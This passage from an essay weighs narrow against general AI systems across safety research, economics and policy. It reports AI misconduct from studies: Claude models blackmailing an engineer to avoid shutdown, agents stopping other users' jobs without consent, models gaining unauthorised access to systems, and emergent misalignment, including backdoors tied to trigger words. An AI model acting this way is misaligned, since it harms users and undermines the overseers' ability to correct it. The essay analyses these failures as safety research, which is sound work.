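Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. The programmers tended to stay within their assigned part of the work, and were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harm when they found one. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained the gap on the news task less well.

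Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. It works by giving one agent a wider job. The study used only Claude models and deliberately set two goals in conflict, so other teams may have smaller gaps.

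Agents that work for different people have a further problem, because none of them has the job of looking after the group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, set up 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. They compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

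| Setting | Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

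In the fourth setting, where the task was to place a group food order or book lodging, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

The teams failed in different ways. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, although the agents could still read shared patient notes.

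Clear instructions fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on what other callers told them, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate then rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, although a single agent might also have improved with such instructions. The best remedy differed between settings, so a company would need to find out what its own team needed.

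All of these agents ran on general models, but each had a narrow job, as in Drexler's open agency. Drexler expected rival services to find it hard to collude, but these teams did badly without colluding. Splitting work into narrow jobs seems to make group failures more likely unless someone is responsible for the whole. General agents have the same problem, since they also have to share budgets, calendars and roads. The harm can extend to everything the group runs, and people may notice it late because each part looks fine when tested alone. The flash crash was obvious within minutes only because share prices are public.

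### Misuse of a narrow system

Systems that do one job well can be dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that studies chemical weapons held a conference on the misuse of new technology. One participant was a small drug company whose software helped to design medicines and avoid toxic side effects. Its staff had the software look for toxic molecules instead. It produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The staff described the experiment the following year in Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues' *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

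The toxicity figures were the software's own predictions, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because so many chemical agents already exist. That is a fair objection to the idea that the software created a new danger by itself. But narrowness still gave no protection, which is what matters for comparing the two paths. Software that can avoid poisons has to contain some information about what makes a molecule poisonous, so the harmful use fell within the same narrow scope as the beneficial one.

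Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes a broader version of this argument. A malicious expert could misuse a model that is very good at biology and mediocre at everything else, and a model that is good only at hacking could support large-scale attacks. The article predicts that uneven systems like these will cause the first society-wide disasters, before anyone builds AGI. However, one of its examples of existing harm is flattery by GPT-4o, which is a general model. That example shows that AI can do harm without matching people at everything, but not that a narrow system can.

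A general model can be misused in more ways than a narrow one, and it can help a beginner with several steps of a plan rather than one. But its developer can train it to refuse requests that seem to have a harmful purpose. A program that designs molecules cannot judge its user's purpose, so its owner has to control who may use it, and the owner loses that control once anyone can download the program. People are likely to notice misuse later than other failures, because the user hides it and the system is working as designed.

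### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond its task

Researchers reported in 2025 that training a general model to misbehave in one small way can change its behavior in many other ways, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, in which the researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. These included a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband consider hiring a hitman, and a claim that AI should enslave humans.

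On eight questions, 20% of the retrained model's answers were harmful in this way, while the original model gave no such answers. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These percentages do not show how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use, because the questions were few and deliberately chosen.

In further experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples probably mattered more than the code itself. A model that learns to insert flaws into a user's code without saying so may be learning to be an assistant that harms people.

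Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. The effect spreads unevenly, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the extra training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. This might eventually help developers decide where to look for it.

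A company that tested only the skill it had trained could easily miss broad misbehaviour caused by the same training. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request, so tests without that word would not reveal the problem. Stopping the training early is not a dependable remedy, because the skill and the broad misbehaviour do not develop separately enough for a developer to keep one and avoid the other.

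The effect depends on the model having other behaviour to change. If someone trained AlphaGo to lose, it would play bad Go and do nothing else. This is the clearest safety advantage of systems that are narrow in both training and ability. A narrow product that runs on a general model lacks this advantage, and companies often specialise general models with this kind of extra training. A bank that trained one on poor financial advice might also change how it answers medical questions. Restricting the product to banking would hide most of that change from customers but would not undo it.

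### Does good behaviour spread too?

The general-first path would be much safer if good behaviour spread as readily as bad. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers compared several ways of training a model out of this:

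| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in three fictional dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the last kind | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last method used one twenty-eighth as much text as the one above it, and its examples looked much less like the test. It also did best on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. This is dangerous because developers could believe they had solved the problem when they had only made it harder to detect.

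The reasoning in the examples seems to be what reduced misbehaviour. Before using the advice for training, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude revise it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

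*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more support to the hopeful view. AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and the agents would have no test to train against for an unknown fault.

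Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments, since a few methods can generalise well even if many others do not. But a general-first developer cannot assume that a system that behaves well in tested situations will also behave well in untested ones.

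Lindsey also worries that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make misbehaviour harder to notice by reading their output. The stakes have also risen. Anthropic has reviewed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems during a security test.

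### Which failures a narrow scope limits

How much narrowness helps depends on whether it lies in the system's ability or only in its permissions.

| Failure | Narrow ability | General model with narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Edge error | Easier to say where the edge is, but less knowledge for coping beyond it | More knowledge for coping, if the model can recognise when it is out of its depth |
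| Fleet-wide error | Little help, since the copies are still identical | Little help, and one faulty model can affect many different products |
| Group failure | Likelier, because more systems have to work together | Likelier when each agent attends only to its own job |
| Misuse | Rules out other misuses, but not misuse of the system's one skill | Helps only while the operator controls access to the model |
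| Spreading misbehaviour | Strong protection | Limits what the model can do, but not how its training has changed it |

The best reason to build systems with narrow abilities is that misbehaviour in a general model might spread to work that nobody thought to test. Fleet-wide errors and misuse call for other precautions, such as releasing updates gradually, keeping enough staff for emergencies and checking who is using the system.

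Group failures, by contrast, are a greater risk with many narrow systems. A hospital that replaced one general model with 50 narrow ones would face little risk of misbehaviour spreading between tasks, but it would have many more handovers at which a patient's problem could be left with no one responsible for it. It would need a person or system to oversee the whole process, with broad enough knowledge to recognise a problem and enough authority to fix it.

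## Whether narrow systems can compete

Developers who choose narrow systems for safety still have to compete with general ones. Three things could stop them:

- General systems may do the specialists' own jobs better.
- A company that widens its product slowly may run out of money.
- A country that keeps to narrow AI may fall behind countries that don't.

Any of these could be true without the others. Waymo could have the best driving software in the world and still go bankrupt.

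### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case against specialised AI comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and described a pattern:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. The program improves, and the researchers find this satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
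4. A simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes the program.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount. Suppose (with invented numbers) that expert knowledge helps a program as much as ten times the computing power would, and that the price of computing halves every two years. If a simpler rival can use the extra computing and the expert program can't, the rival will catch up in less than seven years on the same budget.

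In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

These examples concern how developers build a system, not how many jobs it does. The programs that beat the world champions at chess and Go could each play only one game. Sutton's lesson therefore gives a narrow-first company reason to rely on learning and computing power, as Waymo increasingly does, but it does not imply that one model trained on everything will beat a model trained for a single job.

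Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction between methods and products in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept the lesson for methods but say it has never been close to true for finished products. For example, a social media company's recommendation system may run on a very general learning method but still need something like a million lines of ordinary code. So a specialist company can still have an advantage in everything around the model.

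### Mathematics

In mathematics, general models have caught up with specialised ones on the best-known test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It gives school pupils six problems worth seven points each.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | How general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 (silver level) | Specialised in mathematics |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 (gold level) | General |
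| 2025 | A version of Google's Gemini | 35 (gold level) | General, with some preparation for the contest |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | An AI assistant |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | A large language model |

In 2024, people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' nine-hour time limit.

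The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for IMO questions. Google, by contrast, gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general advice on IMO problems.

The 2026 systems also seem to be general models, or to run on them. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, presented its entry as a large language model. An unsigned web page, *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, says that Celia, the assistant on Huawei's phones, used the company's openPangu 2.0 Pro model. The scores do not show how much extra training or software either company added for the contest.

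An investor, Deedy Das, provided better evidence by giving the 2026 questions to four other models. Three were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which sell general models, and one was from Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics. All four got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The contest has become too easy to show whether specialising still helps.

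Specialised systems have kept improving too. On 30 Olympiad geometry problems, the first AlphaGeometry solved 25, while human gold medallists averaged 25.9. The Star's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) reported that TongGeometry, a newer specialist, was the first system to beat the gold medallists. It also writes problems, and a Chinese competition used one of them as its only geometry question in 2024. But a system that only does geometry now has to offer something a general model doesn't, such as a lower price.

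### Finance and medicine

Most published comparisons in finance and medicine tested models that developers have since replaced, so their rankings are out of date. The comparisons are still useful evidence about tuning, which is extra training on one subject.

The newest comparison favours tuning. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of medical models built on its small open models. The larger one scored 87.7% on MedQA, a set of questions styled on American medical licensing exams. Google says this was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost.

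In 2024 Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the medical model did better in 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%; the rest were statistical ties. Some of the gains reported earlier may have come from giving the medical model a better prompt than the general one.

In 2023 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, used prompting to get GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA without any medical tuning. Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%.

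That year Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison in finance. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of questions on company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg had trained largely on financial text. BloombergGPT was better than GPT-4 at picking out the names of people, places and companies, but a far simpler program trained only for that task beat both.

These comparisons did not give narrow and general systems the same resources. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a 2022 essay prize, predicts that with equal data and computing power, a thousand narrow networks would outperform a single general one. The essay offers no measurements, but MedGemma's low running cost gives the idea some support. In practice, though, the resources are unlikely to be equal. A developer can spend much more on a general model because customers in every industry help pay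 for it.

Exam scores are also weak evidence of how well either kind of model would do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect the doctors' suspicions. It was as narrow as IDx-DR, but Epic had not tested it under the conditions in which hospitals would use it.

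### Proteins and robots

Protein structure prediction is the best evidence that general models won't replace every narrow system. AlphaFold learned from structures measured in laboratories and from the sequences of related proteins, and ordinary text contains little of this information. A general model can run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, just as a biologist would.

AlphaFold's designers built in a lot of knowledge about proteins, contrary to Sutton's advice. The 2024 version, AlphaFold 3, has less built-in knowledge and handles more kinds of molecule, including DNA and many drugs. Sutton's pattern may therefore hold within this field, even though the system is still a specialist.

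Robot control looked like another counterexample until October 2026, when a simulated contest called RoboColiseum tested four leading general models. They beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four were worse than a dedicated model called Paimon at handling objects, for example when opening doors or pouring. In one trial, a general model recognised a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it without trouble once someone told it to use the handles.

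By late November, general language models held first and second place on an index that combines several robot benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that the leading system had improved more than ninefold on this index in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. But robots were still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remained unsolved. The most capable systems were also the most expensive, so cheaper specialists could still compete in a factory that needs the same movement thousands of times a day.

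Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with ten household and industrial tasks on a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times and kept only its notes and code. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. If this kind of practice works well enough, a company could give a general model a new job without retraining it, which would be an advantage over specialist models that need new training data for each job.

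General models can also be less safe in a new domain than in the one where developers trained them to behave well. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when answering in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose faults, so this is not a real-world rate. But the results suggest that a general model can surpass a specialist in ability before anyone has made it reliable at the specialist's job.

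### Waymo's finances

Waymo shows that a narrow-first company can attract customers, but it still depends on investors. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. That is about 16 rides per car per day across the 4,488 cars in its November recall.

Most of the cars are in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates for September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in new markets such as Denver.

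Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from California's regulator to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. However, 47.9% of its miles in the third quarter had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo may have driven some of these empty miles to prepare for new areas. The cars stopped for remote help about five times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so empty driving uses staff time as well as electricity.

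Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo but includes it in Other Bets, a division that also sells internet access and contains other businesses. The journalist Joshua Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Bank of America estimated that Waymo itself lost between $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters article in Carrier Management.

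Investors have so far been willing to cover the losses. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October. Even if Waymo accounted for all of the Other Bets loss, this $21 billion would cover about ten quarters of losses at the same rate, though buying more cars would use it up faster.

Alphabet can afford to wait, since it made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in that quarter. Waymo's position would be much weaker if Alphabet stopped funding it, as General Motors did with Cruise. Joshua Hong notes that Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value in one day in October, though analysts blamed this mainly on its search business.

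Narrow AI can also be extremely profitable. Google's search, advertising and YouTube businesses brought in most of the $96.3 billion that its services division earned in the quarter. Google now builds Gemini into many of these products, but it made them profitable with systems that only ranked pages or chose advertisements. A badly chosen advertisement does almost no harm, so Google could release these systems widely and improve them in use. Waymo, by contrast, has to be very reliable before it can earn much.

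### What general models earn

General-model companies earn far more than Waymo. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put it at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, which at an illustrative $20 a ride would bring in about $520 million a year, roughly 1/200 as much.

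The combined total adds figures that the companies calculate differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record all $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that OpenAI's revenue in October was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's.

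High revenue has not made these companies reliably profitable. Anthropic had sales of $17 billion in the third quarter but an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's losses were also growing, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. So general-first companies also depend on investors and could be in serious trouble if their growth stopped.

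You and Bye suggest that much of the growth in 2026 came from coding agents, which became good enough for serious work in late 2025. Customers can run automatic tests on code and undo most mistakes. The general-first companies may have earned their money so quickly because they found a large market where customers can tolerate failures. If so, their growth doesn't show that they can sell to hospitals or airlines as easily.

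### Where reliability earns a premium

A buyer should pay more for a reliable system if failures are expensive and the buyer has to pay for them. The full cost of a task to the buyer is:

price + failure rate × harm per failure × share of the harm that the buyer pays for

Suppose a general system costs $1 per task and fails once in 100 tasks, while a narrow one costs $5 and fails once in 10,000 (the numbers are invented). If the buyer pays for all the harm, the narrow system is cheaper overall whenever a failure does more than about $404 of harm. That makes the general system cheaper for drafting emails and the narrow one cheaper for reading X-rays, where failures do more harm.

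Liability law determines how much of the harm the buyer or the developer pays for. If the buyer in this example pays for only a tenth, the narrow system is worth its price to the buyer only when a failure does more than about $4,040 of harm, compared with about $404 if the buyer pays for all of it. When the harm falls between these two figures, the buyer who pays a tenth will choose the general system, and other people will bear most of the cost.

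Driver assistance leaves much of the liability with the car's owner, whereas a robotaxi company has no driver to blame. But warnings to drivers do not always protect the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, although it found the driver two-thirds responsible. Tesla said it would appeal.

Insurance can turn a good safety record into lower costs, because insurers set prices according to expected claims. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles in 2024. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers would have had. An insurer can make this comparison for a robotaxi because it has decades of claims from human drivers. It has no such record for a general model that does a different job for every customer, so it may charge more for the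 uncertainty or refuse to cover the risk.

Permits can be worth even more, since a company without one cannot sell the service at all. Waymo is allowed to charge for driverless rides in California, but Tesla is not. A company can still lose this advantage. Waymo's California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, while its freeway service was paused. They recovered to 357,000 a week in September as freeway service returned. Hubbard notes that the timing is consistent with the pause causing the fall but does not prove it.

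These three mechanisms protect narrow-first companies only in markets where governments or courts make failures expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such rules already slow the spread of AI in high-stakes work. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think a major reason is that simple models are easier to check. An old, simple product can therefore compete with a more capable one for a long time.

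### The race argument

Even if narrow-first companies can make money, a country or developer that gives up general AI may worry about rivals. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders. The US government made a national version of the argument in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which it titled *Winning the Race*. The argument has four premises:

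1. General AI gives its owner a large advantage over anyone who has only narrow AI.
2. Rivals will build it whether or not a careful developer does.
3. The world is safer if the careful developer is among the first to have it.
4. Nobody can make everyone hold back.

If all four are true, a careful developer that keeps to narrow AI loses its influence and prevents nothing.

A simple model shows how the race can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build general AI. Building it alone gains a country 10 points and costs the other 10, while the advantages cancel out if both build. Each country that builds also adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost both countries 100 points, an average cost of 5. One country's expected results are then:

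| | Rival keeps to narrow AI | Rival builds general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to narrow AI | 0 | −15 |
| Build general AI | +5 | −10 |

The country does better by building, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and both get −10, although each would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

If each builder instead added a 15% chance of disaster, a country that built would gain 10 points and lose 15, so both countries would hold back without an agreement. Whether countries race therefore depends on how dangerous they believe general AI is. Those who think disaster is likely can try to convince the other side, while those who think the risk is small have little reason to stop.

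Real competitors, however, do not know the risk, and a company's leaders may receive most of the gains while the public bears most of the danger. A careful developer may also become less careful under commercial pressure, which would undermine the third premise. By joining the race, the developer gives its rivals more reason to hurry, so it may be partly responsible for the situation the second premise describes.

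### Is general AI such a large advantage?

One reply, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, denies the first premise. It predicts that companies and armies with many narrow systems will beat those with a single general one, so nobody will bother with general AI. It also argues that a network cannot carry out a plan with several stages once its training has finished, because it does not remember which steps it has completed. Both claims have held up poorly. Companies pay more than $100 billion a year for general models, and these models carry out long plans by keeping notes.

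Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of this reply. They argue that a country benefits from AI when people put it to use, which requires new products, training and changes to how organisations work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around it. If AI spreads the same way, being first to a new model gives a country less of an advantage than proponents of the race argument assume, and a rival can catch up while everyone is still learning to use it.

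The evidence on how quickly AI is being adopted is mixed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. That is still a small share of work, but AI revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, which looks much faster than electrification. Slow adoption elsewhere would matter less if AI developers can use each model to build the next one sooner.

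### Regulation by use

Governments can regulate what people do with AI and leave developers free to build general models. Narrow systems may then win the regulated markets because they are easier to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor support such rules for high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks go further and want a pause for police forces.

This approach partly avoids the race, because a foreign company must meet the same rules to sell in the country. It also has a better record than the other replies. The FDA's approval process limited autonomous diagnosis to systems that had passed trials. After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators introduced new automatic pauses in share trading. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways within days of the November incidents.

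But these rules don't stop anyone from building a general system, or from using one in ways that need no permit. An AI developer that uses its own model for research needs no approval from a medical or transport regulator. Military uses are often exempt too, and governments may fear falling behind there most. Regulation by use has worked against specific failures in some industries, but there is little reason to expect it to slow a race for general AI.

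### Liability that rises with generality

Governments could also make developers more liable for general systems than for narrow ones. Aguirre supports this, along with lighter treatment for limited tools. The extra liability would raise the price of general systems, so a narrow-first company could charge more and still compete.

No country has tried making liability rise with how general an AI system is, so there is no direct evidence that this works. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software. They hold producers liable for defects, but the liability does not rise with how general a product is.

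Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to avoid the disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed requiring developers to carry insurance and to pay extra damages for smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. Developers would then pay for the risk before a disaster happened, but courts would have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been.

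A country that acted alone might also drive developers abroad. Applying the rules to every system sold in the country, wherever it was built, would reduce this problem for products but not for research.

### International agreement

An agreement would answer the race argument, since nobody who held back would fall behind. Aguirre wants countries to agree to cap computing power. No treaty yet limits how general or capable AI may be, so the evidence on whether one would work comes from other technologies, and it is mixed.

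The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended almost all use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Companies could develop substitutes and few countries gained much by cheating, advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing.

Inspectors would detect large AI projects more easily than a hidden laboratory, because the projects need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But computing power is a poor measure of generality. A company might need an enormous computer to train a narrow system for designing proteins, while a small general model could fit on a laptop. Developers also need less computing power to reach a given ability as training methods improve, so countries would have to keep lowering the cap on computing power.

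Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such drastic measures. They expect people to stay in control of AI without these measures, and warn that they could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a cap might leave a few approved companies in charge of AI. Supporters of an agreement reply that people can loosen an unnecessary cap later but may be unable to recover from a disaster. Governments that share this view still have to persuade their rivals to accept inspections, and each government would gain more by cheating as general AI becomes more valuable.
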